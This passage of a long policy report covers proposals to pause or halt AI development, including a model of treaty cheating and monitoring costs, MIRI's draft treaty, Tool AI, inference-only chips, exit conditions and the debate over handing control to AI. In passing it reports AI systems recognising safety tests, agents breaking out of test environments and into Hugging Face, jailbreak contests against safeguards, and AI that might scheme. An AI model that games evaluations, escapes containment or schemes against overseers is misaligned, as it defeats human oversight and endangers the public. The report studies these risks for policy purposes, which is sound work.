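If both countries stop and the follower starts cheating after two years, the gap is still 100 points. But research capacity has doubled twice by then, so the follower's own research adds 13.3 points a month, as much as learning does. So u equals 1, and the catch-up time falls to about 5.2 months. Gan's full calculation, in which research also speeds up during the catch-up, gives a catch-up time of 12 months if the cheating starts when the pause does, 8.61 months if it starts after one year and 5.74 months if it starts after two.

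Tests of the two countries' official models would not reveal this change, because neither model has improved. A rule that seemed safe when the countries signed could also become useless. For example, inspectors required to find any secret project within a year could meet that deadline by finding one after ten months. But if the project began a year into the pause, the follower would have overtaken the leader by then.

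### Why the price of monitoring sets a limit

A government will keep to the agreement if it expects to gain less by cheating. Gan assigns a value to each outcome:

| What the two countries do | Value |
|---|---|
| Both pause | 2.5 for each |
| One advances secretly and the other never responds | 3.2 for the cheat, 0.6 for the other |
| Both race | 1.0 for each |

These values combine how much a country cares about survival, how much it wants to control the future, what development costs, and the chance of a catastrophe. That chance is 10% if both countries pause, 20% if only one does and 40% if neither does. Each country prefers a joint pause to a race, but would do even better if it cheated without being noticed.

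If inspectors catch one country cheating in time, the other restarts its own programme and both end up with 1.0. If they don't, the cheating country gets 3.2. Keeping the agreement is worth 2.5, so cheating is worth less on average if the chance of getting caught is above about 32%.

Inspectors have to find the secret project before it catches up. If finding it would take them 31 months on average, they have a 32% chance of doing so in the 12 months available. To have the same chance in half the time, they would have to work twice as fast, which costs twice as much in the model. The last column of the table shows how much a joint pause is worth to each country after it has paid for enough monitoring, compared with 1.0 for racing.

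| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Longest acceptable average time to find a cheat | Value of pausing after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 31 months | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 27 months | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 22 months | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 19 months | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 15 months | 0.70 |

A joint pause is worth 1.5 more to each country than a race, so neither will spend more than 1.5 on monitoring. At the assumed price, 1.5 buys enough monitoring to deter cheating as long as the catch-up time is at least 6.89 months. The catch-up time falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but the monitoring would cost each country more than it gains by pausing instead of racing.

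A 32% chance of detection makes cheating unattractive on average, but a government that cheats anyway still succeeds 68% of the time. Leaders who feared losing control of the future might demand a 90% chance of detection. This would take six times as much monitoring and cost about 5.2 at the start of the pause. That is more than three times what either country would pay, so the agreement in the example could never begin.

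Countries must also be able to respond in time after they detect cheating. Gan cites a 1989 US government paper on verifying the START nuclear treaty, which separated collecting information from judging whether a violation mattered and having a countermeasure ready in time. If the leader needs two months to restart its programme, cooperation stops being worthwhile after month 10.9 instead of month 18.9.

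### What moves the date

The next table changes one part of the example at a time.

| Change | Shortest catch-up time at which a pause is worthwhile | Last month in which it is worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 months | 18.9 |
| Both countries do equally good safety research | 5.44 months | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.45 months | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.79 months | Never |
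| Compute doubles every three months | 6.89 months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | 6.89 months | Never |

In the baseline, the follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader. Gan estimates that if the agreement required the follower to match the leader's safety research, and inspectors checked that it did, the risk of a catastrophe over a three-year joint pause would fall by about a third. Each country would then have more to lose by cheating and would be willing to pay more for monitoring.

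Halving the price of monitoring would extend cooperation further. In the example's assumed 36-month pause, a country that cheated after month 31.8 would no longer have time to catch up before both countries were due to restart.

Monitoring might become cheaper. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe a secure processor that would sit beside an AI chip and check what the chip was doing. They think engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years, then fit it to existing chips. Inspectors could also limit how fast groups of chips exchange data, so that the chips could answer users' questions but not efficiently train a large model together. But most of the methods they review still need years of research.

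Other changes would make monitoring more expensive over time. A country could spread a training run over many sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each, so inspectors might have to watch fairly small data centres. Scher and Thiergart also list better algorithms, which reduce the compute needed for a violation, among the main difficulties. Gan, however, treats the cost of monitoring as constant throughout the pause.

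A rival with equal compute is the hardest case. If it is still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months through its own research alone, and deterring it from cheating would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. If monitoring cost half as much, an agreement could begin, but by the paper's formula it would last only about five months. If the two countries also have equally capable models, any secret progress would put the cheater ahead, so an agreement is possible only if a small lead isn't enough to win. If a decisive advantage takes the equivalent of 12 months' progress, cooperation lasts until month 12.4.

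A policy that helps the follower catch up can therefore weaken a pause. Gan's results suggest that the open research in *AI 2040* would leave each country with less time to respond if another cheated.

### Would a five-year pause last?

The pause at top-expert level in *AI 2040* is meant to last 60 months, more than three times the 18.9 months in the main example. In the paper's equations, halving the price of monitoring would allow only about three years of cooperation, even if the example's pause were longer than 36 months. A five-year pause would require monitoring at about a sixth of the baseline price. Near the end of that pause, the follower would need little more than a month to catch up, so a government that took six weeks to agree on a response would be too late.

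Gan calls the numbers illustrative and says no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control, so these dates shouldn't be read as forecasts. The follower's six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time come from the AI Futures Project's own estimates, so they aren't independent evidence about its plan. The most reliable result is that the catch-up time shrinks. This result hardly depends on how fast AI improves. Doubling the length of the takeoff moves the last date only from month 18.9 to month 19.1.

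The price of monitoring has a much larger effect. At the start of the example, monitoring uses up more than half of each country's gain from cooperation. The AI Futures Project expects the equipment to add 1% or less to the price of a new data centre. If that is close to the full cost, the expense of monitoring won't end the agreement within five years. But the equipment's price may be a smaller problem than the security risk. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whom Gan cites, argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to verify it can threaten a country's security, a risk the model leaves out.

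The growth of compute matters just as much. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts that growth will slow as companies take longer between planning an AI model and deploying it, which would give an agreement more time. The model also assumes that a secret project's compute grows as fast as everyone else's. If inspectors at the chip factories tracked every new chip, a secret project would be limited to chips it had hidden before the deal, and its catch-up time would stop shrinking because it could not get new hardware. Inspecting factories may therefore do more to preserve a long pause than searching for old chips.

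A country could still take over its licensed data centres openly, which the threat in *AI 2040* to destroy them is meant to deter.

Whether the model fits the real dispute also depends on its assumption that a follower gains something important by overtaking a leader that has stopped. In the example, if the follower cheats from the beginning and the leader waits the full three years, the leader still reaches top-expert-level AI first, in month 39.6. So cheating is worthwhile only if a temporary lead has some immediate use, such as a military one.

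The second is that the leader would really restart after catching the follower cheating. Gan also tries the much higher risks from the physical part of the model, in which a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. At first, the leader would rather let the follower cheat than join such a race, so its threat to restart doesn't deter the follower. Safety research makes the threat credible after about six months, and cooperation is then worthwhile only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Convincing governments that a race would be disastrous makes them want a pause more, but it can also make them less willing to punish someone who breaks it.

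### How earlier treaties ended

According to Astral Codex Ten, Gerald Monroe thought during the 2023 debate that a pause on AI was impossible, citing the many countries that had built nuclear weapons. David Manheim replied that treaties had limited the spread of those weapons, and that countries had successfully banned ozone-destroying chemicals and human cloning.

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and had not resumed when Russia suspended its participation during its war in Ukraine. A few hidden warheads would hardly have changed the balance between two countries with thousands each, so both had plenty of time to respond to cheating. Even so, the treaty lapsed when relations broke down.

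The Iran nuclear deal of 2015 is closer to an AI pause, because its negotiators also thought in terms of breakout time, which for Iran was the time it would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. They wanted to lengthen it from two or three months to at least a year. Some of the limits were due to loosen after ten to fifteen years, and President Obama acknowledged that the breakout time could then shrink almost to zero. The United States withdrew well before then, in 2018, although inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran then openly exceeded them, and by 2023 American officials put its breakout time at under two weeks.

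Both agreements ended because a government publicly decided it no longer wanted to take part, not because of secret cheating. Gan's dates don't account for this, because the model keeps each country's interests fixed for the whole pause. A pause that could last 18.9 months despite suspicion might end sooner if an election changed a government's interests. The model also omits repeated renewals, which could help a pause last longer by giving each government a reason to protect future cooperation.

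The Montreal Protocol of 1987 has lasted much longer. Nearly every country joined, and they have phased out about 99% of the ozone-destroying chemicals it covers. The treaty restricted trade in these chemicals with countries that stayed out, and a fund helped poorer countries switch to substitutes. Gan cites the economist Scott Barrett's argument that environmental treaties work when their terms make it in each country's interest to join and comply.

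Detection was slow even under this treaty, but the delay did little harm. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising for several years. Researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell. The ozone layer could withstand a few years of cheating, and no country could use CFC-11 to dominate the others. Cheating also became less attractive as factories adopted the substitutes.

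Under an AI pause, cheating becomes more attractive every year because the same secret project takes less time to succeed. Gan suggests writing the agreement so that inspectors must find violations faster as the pause goes on, or so that both countries restart at an earlier date.

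## A halt at today's level of AI, and how it would end

The treaty in *AI 2040* would let AI improve for several years before the long pause began. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, wants AI development to stop now and resume only when it is safe. In November 2025, its researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction justifies a halt, which may have to last for decades.

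They recommend this but say that governments don't yet have the will to adopt it. Later, in November 2026, Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called for a pause on advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

### The limits in the MIRI draft

The draft measures training by the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs while it adjusts a model's weights.

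| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| A run of up to 10²² operations | Needs no permission |
| A run of 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | The developer reports it in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors on site must approve it |
| A run of more than 10²⁴ operations | Illegal |
| More than 10²³ operations of further training for a model that has finished pretraining | Illegal |

The upper limit is below the amount of computation companies already use to train models. The DeepSeek model that rivalled American ones in early 2025 took about four times the limit, and gpt-oss-120B, which OpenAI let anyone download that year, took about five times the limit. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model. They also expect that better methods will get more out of the same computation by the time a treaty takes effect.

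Companies could keep running their existing models, and customers could keep using them. The treaty's technical body could also exempt work it considers safe, such as self-driving cars and medical technology, even from the upper limit.

Anyone with more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. At half their rated speed, 16 chips would take about four years to reach the upper limit, which makes an illegally large run impractical outside a monitored facility. But they would reach the lower limit in about two weeks, so a laboratory with 16 chips could do a medium-sized run without permission, and inspectors might never notice.

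The treaty would have to cover every country. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American halt would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a halt by the United States and China alone would last a couple of years before someone else caught up. Members would deny AI chips to countries that stayed out and could then impose sanctions. If sanctions failed, members could take stronger action to disrupt a project working towards superintelligence.

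### Why research would have to stop too

A limit on computation wouldn't stop AI from improving, because researchers keep finding methods that need less of it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by two thirds each year. At that rate, developers could match today's models trained with 10²⁴ operations in a little over four years, using training runs too small to need permission.

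Progress can also come suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computing power needed by about two years' worth of normal progress in one step. Inspectors would have little warning of another advance that size.

The human brain suggests how far such savings could go. Carlsmith has estimated that a computer performing 10¹⁵ operations a second could probably match it. A 30-year-old has lived for about a billion seconds, so by this estimate their brain has learned everything they know with about 10²⁴ operations, the draft's upper limit. The comparison leaves out evolution, which gave the brain a head start. Even so, it suggests that the limit would not rule out human-level AI if researchers found algorithms as efficient as the brain.

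The draft treaty would therefore ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes compliance harder to verify. Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they see no other way to make the halt work. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research. To detect violations, governments could interview these people, reward whistleblowers and use intelligence services.

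Carlsmith doubts that a country could often be sure its rival had stopped such research. Checking has also become harder since the draft appeared, because AI agents now do some of the research. Inspectors would have to look for illegal work by AI agents in data centres as well as by scientists.

### Why MIRI would not wait

Bostrom and *AI 2040* would both stop later, when researchers have more capable models to study and to help with alignment. Scher and colleagues argue against waiting because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, so trying to stop just in time may mean stopping too late. They add that chips will spread to more places and that governments may build secret data centres.

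Their third reason is that a dangerous model is much harder to control once it exists. If a model could cause a catastrophe simply by running, governments would have to supervise its use as well as the training of new models. A model that could do AI research would also need supervision, because it might discover algorithms that made up for the limits on chips.

AI may already be at the beginning of that stage. METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, and in July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The 2025 draft focuses on preventing training and would leave existing models in use. A halt that began now would probably also need rules about who may use those models for AI research and hacking.

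The deeper disagreement is over whether people can get useful alignment work from AI they don't yet trust. *AI 2040* relies on guards, slow connections and rival AI systems to control such AI while it works. Scher and colleagues call relying on such AI an irresponsible gamble. They expect early human-level AI to be either too weak to solve alignment quickly or too dangerous to rely on. If so, waiting for better models gains little, but if they are wrong, their halt would deprive researchers of their best tools.

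They accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but would prepare for a longer one because nobody knows how hard alignment is. Governments could shorten the halt if alignment turned out to be easier. Each extra year would add to the deaths that Bostrom counts.

### Higher caps and "Tool AI"

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, would set much higher limits. In *Compute accounting technical details*, an appendix to his essay on keeping AI under human control, he suggests capping training at 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times MIRI's limit. He also suggests capping a model in use at 10²⁰ operations a second, about what 100,000 H100s can do at full speed.

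Aguirre counts all the computation that contributed to a model. If a company trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, it has to count the computation used to train the large one too. Otherwise, companies could stay under the cap by passing a powerful model's abilities on to a smaller one.

His plan begins with the US government asking companies to stop any training run that might exceed the cap. The government might withdraw the request if other countries refused to do the same. Within about a year, it would require companies to register large runs and chipmakers to build remote controls into their chips, so that big clusters would need regular permission to keep computing. An international agency would later take over the caps, and could lower them as algorithms improved or raise them if developers could prove that their systems were safe.

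If research continued and the computation needed for a given capability kept falling by two thirds a year, the agency would have to lower the training cap to MIRI's level within a little over six years only to hold capability steady. Aguirre's plan would interfere less with science at first than MIRI's, but it would need frequent cuts to the cap, which the industry would oppose.

Aguirre wants companies to build "Tool AI" within the caps, which people can control and use without handing important decisions to it. He classifies systems by their autonomy, generality and intelligence. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is highly intelligent but does only one job. GPT-4 can attempt almost anything but has little autonomy. His rules become stricter as a system combines more of these properties. Before releasing a system that is strong in all three, a developer would need approval,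 a permanent off switch and guaranteed limits on the harm the system could do.

Today's most capable agents probably have all three properties, and no company can offer such guarantees. Tool AI could therefore take some current products off the market, while the MIRI draft would let them stay. Aguirre argues that society would lose surprisingly little. For example, biologists with powerful narrow tools could still speed up medicine, though he concedes that cures would take longer.

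The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that studies emerging technologies, developed the same idea into a scenario called the Tool AI Pathway, in which society gets many of the expected benefits of AGI from controllable systems with limited agency. Nearly every expert interviewed for the project preferred such a future, at least for the near term. Aguirre contributed to the project, so the sample was not neutral.

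Support for the scenario also seems to depend on it being temporary. In an online discussion, a commenter reported that only one of 39 respondents to an Effective Altruism Forum survey had voted to ban AI agents, in a question that implied a permanent ban. The project replied that the experts had mostly seen Tool AI as an interim solution and might have reacted differently if it were "locked in forever".

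### Chips that can run AI but not train it

In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers at Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions proposed a "hardwired pause" of about ten years. Under the proposal, chip factories would stop making chips that can train new frontier models and make "inference-only" chips instead. These would run existing models efficiently but lack the operations needed for training. Nautilus interviewed two of the researchers in *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*.

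Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* explains that governments would phase out the old training chips as new ones arrived. Some new chips could have a single approved model built into their circuits. Companies have little reason to buy such chips now, because the built-in model would soon be outdated. That drawback would disappear if nobody could train a better model.

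This design would leave much less overhang than a pause that let ordinary chip production continue, and a country that wanted to cheat would have fewer suitable chips every year. But the halt would also take longer to end, because factories would have to switch back to making training chips before anyone could resume at full scale, even if researchers had already solved alignment.

### Life during a halt

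Kokotajlo expects existing AI to change society as much as the internet over 20 years, even if no company trains a better model. But people would have much more time to adjust than in *AI 2040*, where most lose their jobs within a few years. As long as models were reliable only on short tasks, as in the company data Naam cites, companies would need people to assign and check the work. Some jobs would still disappear as companies built better software around the models they had.

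Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a treaty with the group PauseAI, calls this future "Pause World". She imagines governments asking how much AI they should build instead of how much they can. Patients would benefit from narrow medical AI after proper trials, and academics would have time to catch up. Peer-reviewed papers now usually describe models at least a year old, so most people who understand the newest systems work for the companies that make them or depend on those companies.

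Elmore leaves the hardest problems open. People would still have to decide how to support those who lost their jobs, how much inequality to accept and which responsibilities only humans should have. They would also have to find out whether alignment is possible, or whether AI must stay below some level forever.

Other supporters of a halt care more about social reform than about technical research. They would use the time to improve how societies make decisions together and to establish new rights. These might include the right to appeal to a human when a machine makes an important decision about them, to speak to a person at any large company, and to be paid when a developer uses their data. None of this requires a halt, but during one, legislators could write rules for a technology that wouldn't change before the rules took effect.

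During a halt at today's level, people would keep final authority and, in most work, the skill to judge what AI was doing. Existing systems would still be dangerous. Criminals could keep using them, and agents that broke out of their test environments in 2026 could do so again.

### Deciding that it is safe to resume

Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting the halt. Alignment research would need a years-long record of success, and experts would have to agree that its methods work on superintelligence. Governments would need strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a single, globally monitored project would take development forward. World leaders might also want solutions to unemployment and the concentration of power. The conditions leave open who would judge whether they had been met.

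Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examines this problem for a treaty that caps training compute. A "relaxation condition" lets the cap rise, and a "termination condition" ends the treaty. Finke looked at earlier agreements on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships, climate change and the ozone layer. None includes a test for ending the treaty once it has done its job. They mostly set out how a dissatisfied country can leave.

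A good condition, in Finke's analysis, should meet four criteria. It should be accurate, so that countries meet it only when the danger has really fallen. Everyone should be able to verify that they have met it. It should leave each country enough sovereignty to change its mind, and earlier treaties should offer a successful precedent. Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent, and grades seven options:

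| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None stated | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed end date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| A country leaves because of extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No incidents of harm from AI | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Enough progress in safety research and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
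| A new body writes the conditions later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

The most accurate condition for ending the halt is also one of the harder ones to verify. A fixed date is easy to verify but unrelated to safety, and companies could spend the last year preparing to race. If the condition were an incident count, someone who wanted the halt to continue could cause incidents on purpose. A clean record with today's models would also be little evidence that more powerful ones are safe.

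Finke recommends a five-year treaty that sets up an organisation to propose the conditions, which would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members couldn't agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it. A country could leave earlier because of extraordinary events if it gave four months' notice. Finke chose that period because the fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members would have some time to respond if a country outside the treaty started to catch up.

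### A misuse test as an exit condition

Suppose a treaty allowed the cap to rise tenfold once a model had passed a public test for misuse. Testers would compete for a large prize by trying to get harmful answers from it. Finke, citing Zou and colleagues, describes a similar trial in which testers spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to get answers to ten harmful requests. Many got answers to some, but nobody got answers to all ten. When the developers then opened the test to the public, several people got answers to all ten within five days.

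The result would therefore depend on how the condition was worded. If a model passed as long as no single tester got all ten harmful answers, this model would have passed, and the cap would have gone up a few days before the public showed that the safeguards didn't work. If a single harmful answer meant failure, this model would have failed, and perhaps every model would, since developers have never managed to block all such requests.

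The test covers only one danger, that a model would help a terrorist. A model could refuse to do that and still pursue aims of its own. It could also behave well because it recognised the test, which Astra can often do. The test provides little evidence about the larger models that companies would build after the cap rose.

This test is easier to verify, because both governments could watch the contest and repeat successful attacks. They would need to agree in advance on which answers count as harmful, and to confirm that the tested model was the one companies planned to use. Either country could also influence the outcome, by telling its best testers to keep quiet about an attack if it wanted to end the halt, or by paying experts to find one if it wanted the halt to continue.

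A prize open to testers everywhere for many months would make both tactics harder. The test could then be a useful minimum requirement, but governments would also need evidence about the model's aims. Finke considers a condition that would require researchers to explain a model's outputs completely in terms of features they understood. Such evidence would be harder for a model to fake, but researchers have no agreed way to decide when an explanation is complete.

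### Could a temporary halt become permanent?

Since 2023, critics have warned that a temporary ban on AI could last indefinitely. Governments usually either lift a moratorium quickly or turn it into a lasting ban. The 1974 halt to recombinant DNA experiments lasted only about a year, but many countries still prohibit human cloning. In 2011, Germany suspended its older nuclear power stations for three months after the Fukushima accident, then closed all its reactors over the next twelve years.

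Strict rules can have the same effect as a ban. Americans can legally build nuclear power stations, but the country's nuclear capacity has hardly grown since 1990. An AI regulator could likewise accept applications for new models and never approve one.

The critics give several reasons to expect this for AI. No developer can prove that a model is safe to people who fear it may hide its intentions. Compute overhang makes restarting more dangerous the longer a pause continues, so a cautious government has more reason to wait each year. A halt would also gain supporters once it was in place, such as workers whose jobs it protected.

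They also expect a permanent halt to become oppressive. As computing gets cheaper, more people could train a powerful model, and a government that wanted to stop them all might have to watch everyone. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their own measures, such as tracking researchers, could help an authoritarian government. They answer that one to ten people might control a superintelligence built on the present path. They want to stop algorithmic research partly so that governments never need to monitor home computers.

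The historical cases only partly support the warning. Germany had decided in 2002 to phase out nuclear power, so the moratorium revived an existing plan. Cloning a person offers little profit or military advantage, while AI offers a lot of both, so governments and companies would push much harder to resume AI development. Trump already refuses even to slow it down. The arms treaties that the United States and Russia abandoned also suggest a halt is more likely to collapse too early than to last forever.

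In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), the researcher Katja Grace argues that the risk of not restarting for an extremely long time is low, because people are unlikely to forget about AI if it is as valuable as its supporters believe. She compares the worry to that of someone on fire who doesn't want the flames put out in case they can never get warm again. She also thinks the harm from too much regulation is tiny compared with the harm from too little.

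Her reply is persuasive that a halt wouldn't last forever, but less persuasive that it wouldn't last decades, because a society can remember a technology and still fail to agree on using it. The voting rules in the MIRI draft make such a deadlock more likely. The United States and China would be the first members of its council, and either could veto a higher limit. The technical body's director could tighten the limits immediately for 30 days if there were a security risk, but the council would have to approve any lasting change.

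Finke's treaty, by contrast, ends unless its members agree to continue it. This protects against a permanent halt, but a government that wanted to race could reject every proposed condition and wait for the treaty to expire. Even a fixed term doesn't guarantee that a treaty will end. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty began in 1970 with a term of 25 years, and its members extended it indefinitely in 1995.

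### Would investors come back?

The newest argument that a pause would be permanent is about investment. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, a LessWrong post of 30 November, wolajacy (2026) attributes AI progress to cheaper computing and growing investment, which depends on momentum and market sentiment. A pause that broke this momentum would probably cause an "AI winter", a long period with little funding, and restarting would be difficult. Only the slow improvement of chips would continue. wolajacy considers never building superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction, and thinks now may be the best chance to build it.

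A sudden halt could frighten investors. Companies would immediately have to find paying customers for much of the compute they now use for research.

But investors returned to AI after funding collapsed in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, although the second recovery took well over a decade. Those collapses came after AI had disappointed its backers, whereas during a halt customers would still pay for models that worked, and companies could keep improving the products they built around them. The hardwired pause would also create a market for new inference chips. Its supporters told Nautilus that it would not crash the American economy.

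If investment did collapse, the compute overhang would also be smaller. A pause can lead to an AI winter or to a sudden leap in capability, but either outcome makes the other less likely.

Progress could continue even if investment never grew again. If chips kept getting cheaper at the historical rate Belrose used, companies could train with ten times as much compute after about eight years without spending more. This would be far too slow for investors who expected superintelligence in 2027, but it would give researchers years to study each generation of models before the next.

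## Handing decisions to AI systems

If a pause succeeds, people will still be in charge when it ends, but they may have AI systems that could govern better than they do. They could keep final authority, transfer some of it deliberately, or lose it gradually without deciding to. *AI 2040* sets out a plan for a deliberate transfer, which Teslo calls the most concrete account of a handover.

### What would change in 2040

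Scott Alexander describes the transfer on Astral Codex Ten, in a summary that the AI Futures Project has not officially endorsed. Around 2040, governments would give AI systems the "sovereignty layer", his term for the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons and coups. People would keep the "policy layer", so the American president and China's leader would still make day-to-day decisions. If someone attempted a coup and tried to launch nuclear missiles for no reason, the AI system in control of the missiles would refuse.

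Alexander's reason is that the main dangers of a long delay come from people. A government might break the deal, run a secret project or start a nuclear war. Aligned AI systems with the final say could prevent this, and the world could then take as long as it needed over superintelligence. In the scenario, AI starts improving rapidly soon after the transfer, but Alexander says this is only for the sake of the story. He would give the AI systems until 2100 to make sure superintelligence was safe if they wanted that long. The LessWrong post *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* also suggests that a handover might slow technology down. People usually expect the opposite, because they see a handover as a way to win a race.

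The transfer would end the period of human dominance, even though people would go on governing. Human dominance lasts only while a government can enforce an order that AI systems resist, and these systems would have the power to refuse. People would keep setting policy only because the AI systems were willing to let them.

The boundary between the two layers would also be hard to draw. Suppose a president postpones an election by six months after a terrorist attack. Supporters call this an emergency measure and opponents call it a coup. An AI system with the power to stop coups would have to decide who was right, and nobody could overrule it. Constitutional courts sometimes settle similar questions, but people can replace their judges or amend the constitution.

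### What people would have to know first

Alexander would hand decisions to AI systems only when people are very certain that the systems are fully aligned. Before then, researchers would deliberately build misaligned systems under tight control and study their behavior. In the best case, researchers would replace today's kind of AI with a more mathematical kind and prove that it was aligned, or at least that it would let people correct it.

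People would also have to choose what to align the systems with. The systems could follow government orders, follow the general will of humanity or search for moral truths themselves. Alexander expects each country to build in its own values or leave the choice to companies and individuals. The AI systems would then settle any conflicts by bargaining with each other in ways that people couldn't understand.

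*Types of Handoff to AIs*, another LessWrong post, treats trusting AI and letting it decide as separate steps. Someone could trust an AI system to tell the truth and obey orders but still have good reason not to put it in charge of everything, because it might make bad decisions.

The post compares handing AI every decision with a child king letting a Grand Vizier run his kingdom. The king's word is still law, but predicting whether the kingdom will invade its neighbour would require studying the Vizier. A president who made every decision from an AI system's briefings would be in much the same position. AI could control the policy layer in practice while people still held it in law.

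The systems would also have to build trustworthy successors. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* describes a "Basin of Good Deference", in which AI systems are aligned, wise and competent enough to make the next generation better in all three respects. If each generation passes its faults on to the next, faults that grow by 10% each time would more than double in eight generations, while faults that halve each time would fall below 1% of their original level after seven. The first generation could pass the same tests in both cases, so people would need evidence about how the systems design other systems, as well as how they behave.

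Researchers are far from having such evidence. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). A researcher interviewed by Tom Reed thinks the companies' alignment plans might work, but sees no compelling evidence that they will keep working as AI moves from human-level to superhuman.

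One participant in the discussion of *Types of Handoff to AIs* argues that giving up control could make sense even with a serious chance that the AI systems are scheming, if the alternatives are worse. A company in a close race might decide that its alternatives are worse. The long pause in *AI 2040* is supposed to keep governments from facing this choice.

The case for a high standard is that a handover may be impossible to reverse. In *Society Is Not Software*, Littlejohn criticises AI companies for releasing a product, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it afterwards. He follows the conservative thinker Edmund Burke, who argued that things are easier to break than to put back together, so anyone who proposes a big change has to justify it. Littlejohn is writing about AI policy in general, but the argument is especially strong here because an AI system with final authority could prevent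 anyone from fixing it.

Even if the systems agreed to return power, people might no longer know how to use it. According to a comment on *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff*, people's decision-making skills would fade without anyone noticing. Officials could still write competent-sounding reviews long after they could no longer do the work themselves. The better the AI systems performed, the more wasteful it would seem to keep people in practice. Governments that wanted a way back might have to make officials run some departments without AI, as airlines have pilots practise flying by hand.

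### The dispute over "handoverism"

In November 2026, Teslo's essay drew attention to "handoverism", the view that humanity should survive but let AI direct its future. An employee of a leading AI company told her that this wasn't his preferred outcome, but that he saw no other option once superintelligence existed. He feared extinction more than a handover. Teslo asks what democracy would mean in such a world, how anyone could establish that an AI system was benevolent, and when most of humanity would get to consent.

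Alexander is one of the few people who argue for handoverism in public. He has written that if people built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose its own direction and humanity's. That would give AI much more control than the transfer in *AI 2040*, which leaves ordinary policy to people.

An article in Forethought's newsletter also argues for a handover, but only to AI systems that think carefully about ethics and act on their conclusions. It warns that systems that merely copied today's values could make 21st-century moral mistakes permanent. A society that had fixed its values in 1700 might still have slavery. But if a system that reasoned about ethics reached a conclusion that almost everyone found abhorrent, people would have no reliable way to tell whether it had discovered a moral truth or was misaligned.

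Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, attacked the idea in a lecture at Harvard in October. He said the AI industry has a "silent consensus" that machines will replace people as the driving force in society, and he urged his audience to reject it. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he thinks people in the industry share this view because the outcome seems inevitable to them, even if they don't think it is good. OpenAI published the lecture with a note saying the opinions were his own.

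Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, collected the other main responses:

- Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, denied the silent consensus and disavowed it.
- Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, warned about companies handing their own work to AI. It wants the government to require reports on how much of this work they have automated, which would reveal a handover but not prevent one.
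- Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, thinks people should keep control and has described how they might do it.
- Dario Amodei had to respond to an Axios report that many people at Anthropic want humanity to surrender some decisions to superintelligent AI. He rejected turning governance over to AI.

The report about Anthropic relied on unnamed sources, and rival executives had not criticised the company by name. Mowshowitz calls the report's framing uncharitable, since anyone who uses an AI agent lets it make some decisions. He found that Amodei's reply matched Amodei's other public statements. The closest thing to contrary evidence was a slide from a 2023 Anthropic presentation, which Mowshowitz doubts had full company approval.

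Sam Altman told the New York Times on 18 November that giving control to AI would be a "terrible idea" and could happen accidentally as well as deliberately, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026). Twelve days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, he and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes compared with people. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future.

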